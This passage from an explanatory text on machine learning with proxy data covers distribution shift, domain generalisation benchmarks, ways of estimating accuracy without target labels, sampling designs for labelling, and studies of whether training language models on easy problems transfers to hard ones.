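Both populations in this example are half positive. Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment imposes a minimum on the combined error when prevalence differs. If alignment gives the features the same distribution in both populations, the classifier flags the same share of each. Suppose half the proxy data but only 2% of the target is positive. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the proxy then flags 50% of the target, so at least 48% of all target cases are false alarms. In general, when the features are aligned, the proxy and target error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 48 points here. Without alignment, the invented classifier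 has a lower total of 32.2 points, with errors of 12.5% on the proxy and 19.7% on the target.

Zhao and colleagues suggest aligning the class proportions as well as the features, which would require a developer to estimate the target's class proportions first. Alignment is most promising when class proportions are similar and the populations differ only in things unrelated to the label, such as lighting. Ganin and colleagues reported considerable improvements over earlier methods on several image benchmarks and on Amazon reviews.

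### Varying the proxy data on purpose

Developers who know how the target will differ can build that variation into the proxy data. In augmentation, they randomly change each training example in ways that keep its label correct, such as cropping a photograph or altering its colours. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as "feature removal", because a classifier trained on every example at many brightness levels can no longer use brightness to predict the label.

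Augmentation might also have helped with the potato leaves. A developer could multiply each laboratory spectrum by a random brightness factor and add a random amount of stray light, so the classifier would have to rely on the shape of the spectrum.

Augmentation must not change which label is correct. Rotating a fall recording around the vertical axis imitates a belt sensor that has slipped around the waist, but tipping it by 90 degrees would make a standing person appear to be lying down. Augmentation also can't add what the developer doesn't know about. Random colours would not have supplied the older people's movements, or the tiny lesions that the carrot detector missed.

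Randomised simulation applies the same idea to generated data. To train a landmine detector, a developer could place a virtual mine in thousands of scenes, each with randomly chosen ground, vegetation, light and camera height. The simulator supplies exact labels. Individual scenes need not look realistic, because the aim is to vary them widely enough that the real target conditions fall within their range.

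The detector can still fail when something the simulator kept constant varies in the target. If every virtual mine lay flat on the surface, the detector might miss one that was tilted or half buried. The random choices must also be independent of the class. If scenes with mines were darker than those without, the detector could learn to rely on brightness instead of the mines themselves. Very wide ranges can also reduce accuracy, since the detector may have to ignore features that would have been useful in the target.

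### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms, including ordinary training, in a shared framework called DomainBed. Each of its seven image datasets contains several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or different camera-trap sites. They trained on all the sources but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose each algorithm's settings using held-back data from the training sources, the average accuracies included:

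| Algorithm | Method | Accuracy on the unseen source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises average error | 67.0% |
| CORAL | Matches the averages and correlations of features between sources | 67.2% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of examples from different sources | 67.1% |
| DANN | Makes sources indistinguishable | 66.4% |
| IRM | Seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every source | 66.0% |
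| Group DRO | Gives more weight to sources with larger errors | 65.5% |

Whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Their networks with ordinary training also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong augmentation. Every algorithm used the same augmentation on a given dataset, so the comparison does not measure how much augmentation helped.

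DomainBed also gave the algorithms no inputs from the unseen source. DANN could only make the training sources resemble one another, so its result does not measure how well it works with unlabelled target inputs, which Ganin and colleagues intended it to use.

Some algorithms did better when the researchers chose settings using labelled data from the unseen source. In a version of the handwritten digits where the relation between colour and label changes between sources, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy with settings chosen this way, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. With settings chosen using data from the training sources, both scored about 52%. So even if an algorithm can solve the problem, a developer without target labels may not find the settings that make it work.

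*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one explanation for the poor results. Many algorithms train the network to reduce a penalty for differences between sources, which can make it worse at the task in both the training sources and the new one. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without increasing the training error, and reports results that support this explanation.

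The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* reached the same conclusion for tabular data. The 2026 landmine study by Lekhak and colleagues did not test adaptation methods, but some of its detectors lost far less accuracy than others. A developer without target labels may therefore gain more from trying a different pretrained network than from adding a special training algorithm.

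### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

The target population has the distribution q(x, y) = q(x) q(y | x). Unlabelled inputs provide information about q(x) but not about q(y | x). If two people received exactly the same email, but one read newsletters and the other discarded them, any method that used only the emails would produce the same filter for both. That filter would misclassify each newsletter for one person or the other, however much unlabelled email the method used.

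Concept shift sometimes comes with a visible change in the inputs. In the example of the spreading cold, the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 50%. Lipton and colleagues note that a change in a classifier's outputs can therefore be a sign of concept shift. They also suggest checking a prevalence correction by reweighting the proxy examples to the estimated class proportions and comparing their inputs with the target inputs. A clear mismatch means that something besides prevalence has changed.

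But a match doesn't prove that the correction is right. With cough as the only feature, reweighting to 50% pneumonia would reproduce the target's inputs exactly, even if the real cause were the cold. More features might expose the mistake, for example if the cold also caused sneezing and pneumonia did not, but another explanation could always fit all the recorded features.

A few labels can distinguish between explanations that no number of unlabelled inputs can tell apart. Suppose the clinic tested 50 of its coughing patients for pneumonia. It would expect about 8 cases if a cold were spreading, 15 if people with coughs were visiting more often, and 40 if there were a pneumonia outbreak.

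## How can one tell in advance whether proxy data will do?

Labelled target examples are the most direct way to tell, but developers can rule out many unsuitable proxies before paying for those examples. Some checks need only the proxy data, and others need only unlabelled target inputs.

### Holding out whole sources

A random split puts examples from every hospital, site or person in both the training and test sets. Developers can make the test more realistic by holding out whole sources. With data from five hospitals, they would train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each.

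Kumari, Alikas and Dev (2026), in *Geographic Imbalance and Spatial Generalisation in Machine Learning*, compared random splits with geographic ones for models that predict the water quality of lakes from satellite data. They used 6,675 water samples, 41.6% of them from the United States, and measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test values. For light absorption by dissolved organic matter, which turns water brown, R² was 0.61 with a random split but only 0.13 to 0.14 when they held out whole countries. For suspended solids, it fell from about 0.7 to between 0.42 and 0.46. Chlorophyll predictions held up best, with an R² of about 0.6 in unseen countries.

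Kumari and colleagues blame the large drop on a shortage of brown lakes in the training data. The two types of model they tried scored almost the same on every split, so choosing the other type would not have helped. However, the 0.13 to 0.14 is a median, and the middle half of the results ran from −1.05 to 0.40. R² also compares a model's errors with the variation in the test data. If all the lakes in a country are alike, even small errors give a low R², which may explain part of the drop.

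The sources to hold out should match the intended use. A fall detector for new wearers should be tested on new people, and one that must work with a new brand of sensor should be tested on a new brand. The number of sources also limits what the test can show. Five hospitals give only five results, however many X-rays come from each. If the accuracies were 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 62%, the average of 82% would be a poor forecast for a sixth hospital, which might resemble the worst of the five.

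The held-out sources are still proxy data. Leaving out one laboratory's data when training a fall detector tests whether it works in another laboratory, where volunteers also fall on purpose, but not whether it detects accidental falls. A poor result is therefore strong evidence that the proxy data will not do, while a good result is only weak evidence that they will.

### Telling proxy inputs from target inputs

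Developers who have unlabelled target inputs can train a second classifier to distinguish these from proxy inputs. They mark each input with its origin, train on half the inputs, and calculate the AUROC on the other half.

A high AUROC shows that the two sets of inputs differ, but the difference may be harmless. If the field camera printed the date in the corner of every photograph, the second classifier could recognise field images perfectly from the date alone, but a disease classifier that ignored the corner would lose no accuracy. A difference in inputs lowers accuracy only if it makes the inputs that the classifier gets wrong more common. Developers should also expect a high AUROC for images, since networks could identify the source of almost every X-ray in the study by Zech and colleagues.

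The check is more informative if the second classifier uses the first one's internal features instead of the raw inputs. Differences that the first classifier ignores, such as the date, should then have little effect. The remaining differences may still be harmless. For example, a change in prevalence alters the distribution of these features but leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Developers can also look at the target inputs that the second classifier recognises most easily, since these are the least like the proxy data and so are good candidates for labelling.

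An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that the proxy is safe either. It does not measure concept shift, and it can stay near 0.5 even when a small group of target inputs is unfamiliar. If 2% of target inputs were of a new kind that the second classifier recognised perfectly, and the rest looked just like proxy inputs, the AUROC would be only 0.51, but the original classifier could be wrong on all of the new inputs.

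### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers output a confidence score with each answer. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses these scores to estimate target accuracy without target labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 875 of 1,000 held-back proxy examples. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 875 of those examples exceed, say 70%. If 650 of 1,000 target inputs exceed 70%, the estimated target accuracy is 65%.

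The method assumes that, in the target condition, the share of inputs above the same threshold still equals the share that the classifier gets right. Some answers above the threshold may be wrong, as long as an equal number below it are right. Garg and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which a classifier relies partly on a shortcut. Their method gave the correct accuracy even when the shortcut became less reliable, but it overestimated accuracy when the target contained fewer clear cases.

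On standard image and text collections, the estimates were usually close. Garg and colleagues put the average error between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points, although their results include an error of 7.1 points on a set of online comments. On new photographs for ImageNet, the best version had an error of 0.8 points. Averaging the classifier's confidence gave an error of 18.1 points, or 6.0 after rescaling the confidence to match accuracy on proxy data.

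The errors were much larger when the target contained new subtypes of the same classes. In four collections built to test this, the best version was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points on average. Developers who use proxy data often face this problem. For example, a fall detector trained without falls on stairs may later have to detect one.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. The clinic where half the patients cough illustrates why. Consider a rule that flags everyone with a cough:

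| Population | Patients who cough | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy population | 26% | 80% |
| Target, if people with a cough visit more often | 50% | 64% |
| Target, if there is an outbreak of pneumonia | 50% | 80% |
| Target, if a cold is spreading among people without pneumonia | 50% | 56% |

The inputs are identical in the last three rows, so any method that uses only target inputs and proxy data gives the same estimate for all three, and that estimate can be right for at most one of them.

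Newer tests are less encouraging than the original results. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods, including the one by Garg and colleagues, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods did well on images that researchers had damaged artificially, for example by adding noise, but generally failed on natural shifts. Yu and colleagues measured whether the methods ranked performance correctly, not how many points off the estimates were. If all the models are within a few points of each other, the estimates can be close and still put the models in the wrong order.

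Confidence can also become less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Declining removed errors less effectively as the inputs moved further from the training data, both on simulated data and on tissue images from another hospital.

Estimates of sensitivity and precision are much worse than estimates of accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested several confidence-based methods on 197 shifts in three image classification tasks. They improved the methods by adjusting confidence separately for each class, but the estimates were still off by an average of 5.8 points for accuracy, 15.0 for sensitivity and 27.0 for precision. Their training data had far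 more examples of some classes than others, as is common when a detector looks for something rare. An error of 27 points in precision could leave a developer unsure whether most alarms were true or false.

The usefulness of a confidence value also depends on the question. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) examined ways to predict whether a program written by a language model is correct without running the program. For deciding which programs to test, the model's confidence in its output lost almost none of its value in a new programming language. Confidence was a weak guide to whether to trust the model's own verdict on a program, and no predictor trained for that purpose carried over to a new benchmark.

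The same paper found that much of the apparent success came from predicting which problems the model could solve. A probe given only the problem did as well as one that was also given the program. An AUROC pooled over all problems therefore overstated how well the predictors could tell correct programs from incorrect ones, much as pooling hospitals inflated the AUROC for pneumonia. The paper recommends also measuring performance within each problem.

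### Labelling a small target sample

A random sample of target examples, labelled by the standards of the target condition, requires no assumption about how the populations differ. For an observed accuracy a on n independent examples, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n]

At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 examples and 4 points with 400, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The number of examples needed depends on how close the result is to the lowest acceptable accuracy. If 70% is good enough, 80 correct answers out of 100 are fairly convincing, since the interval runs from 72% to 88%. If the classifier must reach 78%, even 80% accuracy on 400 examples would not settle whether it does, since the interval would run from 76% to 84%.

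Examples from the same person or place are not independent, which makes the true margin wider. If m examples come from each person and their errors have a correlation of c, then n examples are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent ones. With 100 recordings from each of four people and a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 recordings are worth about 37. A developer would learn more from one recording from each of 100 people.

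Using the target sample to choose between models also tends to make the chosen model's score too high. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer tests them all on the same 100 examples. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 86% on average. The developer can avoid this by choosing the model on one part of the sample and measuring its accuracy on another.

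Rare classes require far more labels. At a prevalence of 2%, it takes about 2,500 random examples to get 50 positives. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, because sensitivity is calculated only from the 50 positives. The jellyfish recordings from the sea had the same problem because they contained few stretches of drifting.

Targeted sampling finds positives with fewer labels. The developer divides the target inputs into groups, labels a larger share of the groups likely to contain positives, and then corrects for the uneven selection. Suppose there are 100,000 target inputs, 2% of them positive, and the classifier with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 21,500. The developer labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged inputs chosen at random and finds:

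| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Positives found | Inputs represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21,500 | 500 | 44 | 43 |
| Not flagged | 78,500 | 500 | 1 | 157 |

The 1,000 labels include 45 positives, compared with about 20 in a random sample of the same size. But the classifier was right on only 543 of the 1,000, or 54.3%, because the sample contains too many flagged inputs. Weighting each label by the number of inputs it represents corrects this. The estimated accuracy is then (44 × 43 + 499 × 157) / 100,000 = 80.2%, close to the true 80.3%.

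Weighting also corrects the estimate of sensitivity, but leaves it very uncertain. The 44 flagged positives represent 1,892 inputs and the single missed one represents 157, so the estimate is 1,892 / 2,049, or 92.3%. If the developer had found no missed positives, the estimate would have been 100%, and with two it would have been 85.8%. Choosing examples by the classifier's flags is an efficient way to measure precision but a poor way to find the positives the classifier misses.

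To find more of the misses, the developer can label extra inputs that scored just below the threshold, or choose inputs using a separate clue, such as a keyword or another model's output. Every input must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and its weight is one divided by that chance. Positives collected from user complaints do not meet this condition because nobody knows what share of errors leads to a complaint, so they can reveal a kind of failure but not how often it happens.

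### Do proxy tests rank models correctly?

Even if a proxy test gives the wrong accuracy, it may still show which model is best. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their internal and external accuracy. They converted each accuracy to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 98% becomes 2. On many pairs of datasets, the results then fell close to a straight line:

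probit of external accuracy ≈ a + b × probit of internal accuracy

For example, if the intercept a were 0 and the slope b were 0.7, a model with 84% internal accuracy would have 76% external accuracy, and one with 98% would have 92%. Both models would lose accuracy, but the second would still be more accurate.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation in external results for ImageNet models tested on new photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. It held for old and new types of model and for different settings and amounts of training data. Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation using two classes that form round clouds of points. If the target clouds are closer together or more spread out, the probit of every linear classifier's accuracy shrinks by about the same factor.

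The line relating internal to external accuracy is sometimes different for pretrained models. On camera-trap photographs, it differed between models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained from scratch, so a model from one group could beat a model from the other internally and lose to it externally. In the landmine study by Lekhak and colleagues, YOLOv8 and RF-DETR-Large were almost tied on Italian images but 37 points apart on American ones.

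Miller and colleagues also found datasets without a clear line. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the external test comes from a new hospital, models with 95% internal accuracy had external accuracies ranging from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Some simple changes to images also weakened the line. It explained only 44% of the variation when the researchers added random noise to each pixel independently, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

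On some datasets, better internal results go with worse external ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, the versions with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. The same pattern appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

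Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because of the models they compared. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared from their own data. Shortcuts can explain the reversal. In the invented example with two sources, the classifier that recognised the source did better on internal tests than the one that used the genuine sign, but worse in the target condition. Training that strengthens a shortcut can improve every internal result while making the classifier worse in use.

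*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested this by changing how strongly an example's source predicted its label and measuring accuracy in the group where each model did worst. Results on internal tests did not reliably predict results on external ones, but the size of the change in the link between source and label did. Developers who expect such a change may therefore learn more from comparing the class proportions in each source than from running another internal test.

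Models with nearly equal accuracy on internal tests can also perform differently in the target condition. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not clearly indicate which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

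They found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system varied more in AUROC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007).

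These results are compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. A proxy test can rank most models correctly when their accuracies range from 60% to 95%, but when they differ by only a fraction of a point, the differences in proxy score are mostly chance, and the features that matter in the target may vary freely between models. A proxy test is therefore better for discarding poor models than for choosing among the best. Even discarding models this way is unsafe when a shortcut or a change in p(y | x) is likely, as it was for the tabular models that Liu and colleagues moved between states.

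Agreement between models might show, without target labels, whether accuracy on target data is linearly related to accuracy on proxy data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the method. The developer measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on proxy inputs and on target inputs, and fits a line to the results. On some datasets, accuracy follows almost the same line, so the developer can use it to estimate target accuracy from proxy accuracy. But the survey warns that neither linear relation holds for all shifts. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. In tests by Garg and colleagues, a simpler method that took the disagreement between two models as their error rate was off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews.

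A proxy can also help developers choose training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Shleifer and Prokop (2019), in *Proxy Datasets for Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks with 36 combinations of settings on two image collections, then repeated the training on smaller parts of each collection. They measured how much of the variation in the full results the smaller runs explained:

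| Training data for the smaller run | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Easiest 50% of examples | 96% |
| Easiest 10% of examples | 81% |
| Random 10% of examples | 41% |
| Hardest 10% of examples | 36% |
| One artificial image per class, optimised for fast training | 3% |

The paper's text gives 20% for the hardest examples, but they are far behind the easiest ones by either figure. The easy examples were those on which a network trained on the full collection had the smallest errors, so finding them required the full collection. Shleifer and Prokop also scored every run on the same 500 images from the original collection, except in tests that left out half the classes. Their result therefore shows that a small, easy training set can be used to find good settings for a larger one from the same source, but not that easy examples from one source can be used to find the best model for another.

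When two models score about the same on a proxy test, a developer can use a few target labels to choose between them. The developer runs both models on unlabelled target inputs and labels only those on which they disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right on each of these inputs, and the inputs on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 40 of 400 inputs and one is right on 28 of the 40. That model is 4 percentage points more accurate on the sample, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good. The 40 labels don't show how accurate either model is, because both could be wrong on many of the other 360 inputs.

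## Can easy problems stand in for hard ones in training language models?

To label a target sample of hard problems, developers need experts, who are scarce and expensive and still make mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts answer about 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad academic exam, but at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions. If those experts labelled a training set of the graduate-level questions, more than a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

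A developer might use easy problems as a proxy for hard ones, for example by training a language model on high-school questions, which many people can label correctly, and then using it on college questions. Researchers study this approach as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge.

### The Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues compared three versions of the same model on the same hard test. One had no training examples for the task, one had easy examples, and one had hard examples. They then calculated the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

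SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Each term is an accuracy on the hard test. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without examples, 58% after training on easy questions, and 60% after training on hard ones. The SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 80%. Training on easy questions gave 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones did, although the model still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong.

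The ratio is sensitive to sampling error when the hard data help only a little. In the invented example, a two-point error in the 60% figure would change the SGR to 67% or 100%.

### Good results from a few easy examples

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC contains school science questions, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts, and GSM8k contains arithmetic word problems. From MMLU they took high-school and college questions in mathematics and science. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, and the main experiment placed eight or ten solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. The results were:

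| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | Lowest expert difficulty rating | Highest rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC | Simple cognitive skills | Complex cognitive skills | 100% | ±20 points |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 reasoning steps | 4 or 5 steps | 72% | ±93 points |
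| GSM8k | 2 or 3 reasoning steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% | ±60 points |

The paper summarises these results as a recovery of 70% to 100%. Only the ARC figures are reasonably precise. For StrategyQA, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, which means easy examples could have been anywhere from useless to better than hard ones.

Recovery also stayed high for most of the other training methods and ways of sorting questions that they tried. They trained a probe on the model's activations or adjusted a small set of added parameters, using 160 examples each time. They sorted questions by length and by how much difficulty smaller language models had with them.

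Ten high-school questions cannot teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the material in pretraining and that the examples led it to use that material. The examples did more than show the answer format, because accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the format stayed the same. Results from very small networks fit this explanation. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained such networks on artificial problems of limited size and depth. The networks were nearly perfect on new problems of the same kind but did far worse on deeper ones.

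Hase and colleagues acknowledge that some test questions may have appeared in the pretraining data. If so, easy examples could have helped the model recall memorised answers to hard questions, and recall would not help with problems that nobody has solved.

### When easy data are the better purchase

If easy data are nearly as good as hard data, a developer may do better to buy a larger set of easy data for the same money. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one and compared training sets of equal cost. Easy data gave higher accuracy on the hard test more often than not. They support the 2:1 ratio by noting that their MMLU set contains 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but these counts are weak evidence of what each question costs to label.

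They also tested the effect of mislabelling on MMLU, assuming that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A 20% error rate is plausible, given how often experts get graduate-level questions wrong.

The advantage shrinks as the difference in difficulty grows. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with 8th-grade science examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. Even 3rd-grade questions provided more than half the benefit of college ones, but given this decline, easy examples may not work as well across much larger gaps.

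### Weak transfer between difficulty levels

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They defined difficulty by how language models performed, using published results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. To turn the results into difficulty scores, they used the Rasch model from educational testing. As *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) sets it out, the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

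P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once gives an ability for every model and a difficulty for every question.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy on each with its accuracy before training. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

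The largest gains were generally in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins, but its accuracy dropped quickly from the middle bins upward. In bins much harder or easier than the training bin, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. For example, on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones.

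The pattern varied by dataset and model. On ARC, training on any difficulty bin changed accuracy very little. On GSM8k, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while the Llama models did not improve in most bins.

### Why the two studies disagree

The questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for language models. In an example from Kordi and colleagues, a 3rd-grade question about a force pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving fell into the hardest bin for models, while an 8th-grade question about the effects of a dam fell into the easiest. Across the datasets, most human measures of difficulty had little correlation with the models' difficulty scores. Training a model on questions that people consider easy therefore covers a wide range of difficulty for models, including many questions that are hard for them.

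This is probably only part of the explanation, because recovery also stayed high when Hase and colleagues sorted questions by how well smaller models performed on them. That was a coarser comparison, between the easiest 30% of questions and the hardest 30%. The human measure of difficulty is also the relevant one for a developer who needs labels, because a question that is easy for models may still require an expert to label it.

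The amount of training differed even more. Putting examples in a prompt changes no parameters, and when Hase and colleagues did train parameters, they generally made 12 updates to a small set added to the model. Kordi and colleagues trained every parameter and went through the training bin five times. At eight examples per update, that is roughly 50 updates for a bin of their smallest dataset and 750 for a bin of their largest. More training gives a model more chance to specialise in one kind of question or to lose abilities it already had.

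Yet extensive training on easy problems does not always do much harm. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained nearly all the parameters of two mathematical language models on competition problems from levels 1 to 3 of a five-level scale. On a test covering all five levels, these models were 0.8 to 3.2 points less accurate than models trained on all five. Because the test included easy problems, the loss on the hard ones may be larger.

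The starting model also affects the results. Hase and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. It correctly answered 4.8% of GSM8k problems of all levels without examples and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen examples. Easy examples can close much of such a gap by getting the model to work through a problem in the expected way. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so their models already had most of this benefit.

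Some of the losses in the later study may also come from the form of the training answers. On competition mathematics, training on the dataset's own answers or solutions made every model significantly worse than it was before training, so Kordi and colleagues replaced these solutions with correct ones written by language models. They describe this replacement only for that dataset, so unsuitable solutions could also have affected results on the other datasets.

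Their design rules out calculating an SGR, because each model trained on every question in a bin, which left none of that difficulty for testing. When easy data bring no gain on hard questions, hard data might not have brought one either. Perhaps no training data would have helped on ARC. On the other datasets, neighbouring bins provide a rough substitute for the missing comparison, and the larger gains from training on them suggest that difficulty matters.

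The two results are compatible if a few easy examples can lead a model to use knowledge it already has, while long training on a narrow range of difficulty mainly improves performance within that range. A direct test would hold back part of each of the ten bins and vary the amount of training with the same starting model.

### Easy and hard problems in reinforcement learning

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program usually checks the final answer, so even hard problems need a known answer. The methods in common use learn from differences between attempts at the same problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, the chance that some succeed and others fail is

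1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Eight attempts at a problem have a 99% chance of including both right and wrong answers if the model solves it 50% of the time, but only an 8% chance if it solves it 1% of the time. The model therefore usually learns nothing from a very hard problem, however good its label is, and the same is true of very easy problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of the groups of eight attempts were either all right or all wrong.

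*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems produced the strongest and most stable improvements. Overly hard problems could damage existing abilities, for example by teaching the model to skip necessary calculations. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) used easier problems as a step towards hard ones rather than a replacement for them. It rewrote hard problems as simpler variants that models could sometimes solve. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

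Other results favour hard problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easier ones, and that hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve. But prolonged training on hard problems could make the model forget how to solve easy ones. The paper suggests that hard problems help most in subjects where the original model is weak, and that forgetting can hide the gains in subjects where it is already strong.

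Disagreement about which problems are hard may contribute to these mixed findings. Researchers often estimate difficulty by letting one model attempt each problem a few times. According to *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), labels for the hardest group had an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 attempts. Kordi and colleagues used far more stable difficulty rankings, which barely changed when recalculated from a quarter of the models.

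The training method can determine whether easy problems help with harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple procedures, such as short plans, and tested them on more complex ones. Reinforcement learning worked best, and every method improved performance on complex procedures except ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers, the method Kordi and colleagues had used. Changing the form in which procedures were written was a greater obstacle than making them harder, with transfer to a different form close to zero or negative.

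*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. Training on grade-school arithmetic and training on very hard mathematics produced average scores within two points of each other. Both generally did worse than training on a mixture of difficulties, so a developer who can label some problems at each level has good reason to include every level.

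A problem can also be convenient because its answer is easy to check, even if the problem is hard to solve. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language model to judge answers and compared training on easy-to-check problems with training on hard-to-check ones. Training on the easy-to-check problems gave an average score of 41.2, slightly below the 43.4 from training on the hard-to-check ones.

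### Reward models trained on easy problems

A model trained on easy problems may learn to recognise good solutions to hard ones even if it cannot learn to solve them. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and the steps of a long solution may resemble those of a short one. Sun and colleagues used this idea to train reward models. They provided solutions and answers for problems at levels 1 to 3 but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. Some reward models scored each step of a solution, some scored the correctness of the final answer, and some did both.

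Weighted voting is one way to use a reward model. The language model writes many solutions, and each solution counts toward its final answer with a weight equal to the score the reward model gives it. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.9. An ordinary majority vote chooses 12, but weighted voting chooses 15 by 1.6 to 0.6.

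Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting in the main experiments, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. A model with 34 billion parameters scored 52.5% on the full test by selecting among 1,024 solutions per problem. The approach also worked for programming. Using a reward model trained only on introductory tasks to choose the best of 16 programs raised the number of interview-level tasks solved from 18 to 32 out of 300 (6.0% to 10.7%).

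Sun and colleagues also used the reward models in reinforcement learning, but the results on hard problems were less convincing. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The two starting datasets differ in who wrote the solutions and how the steps were labelled.

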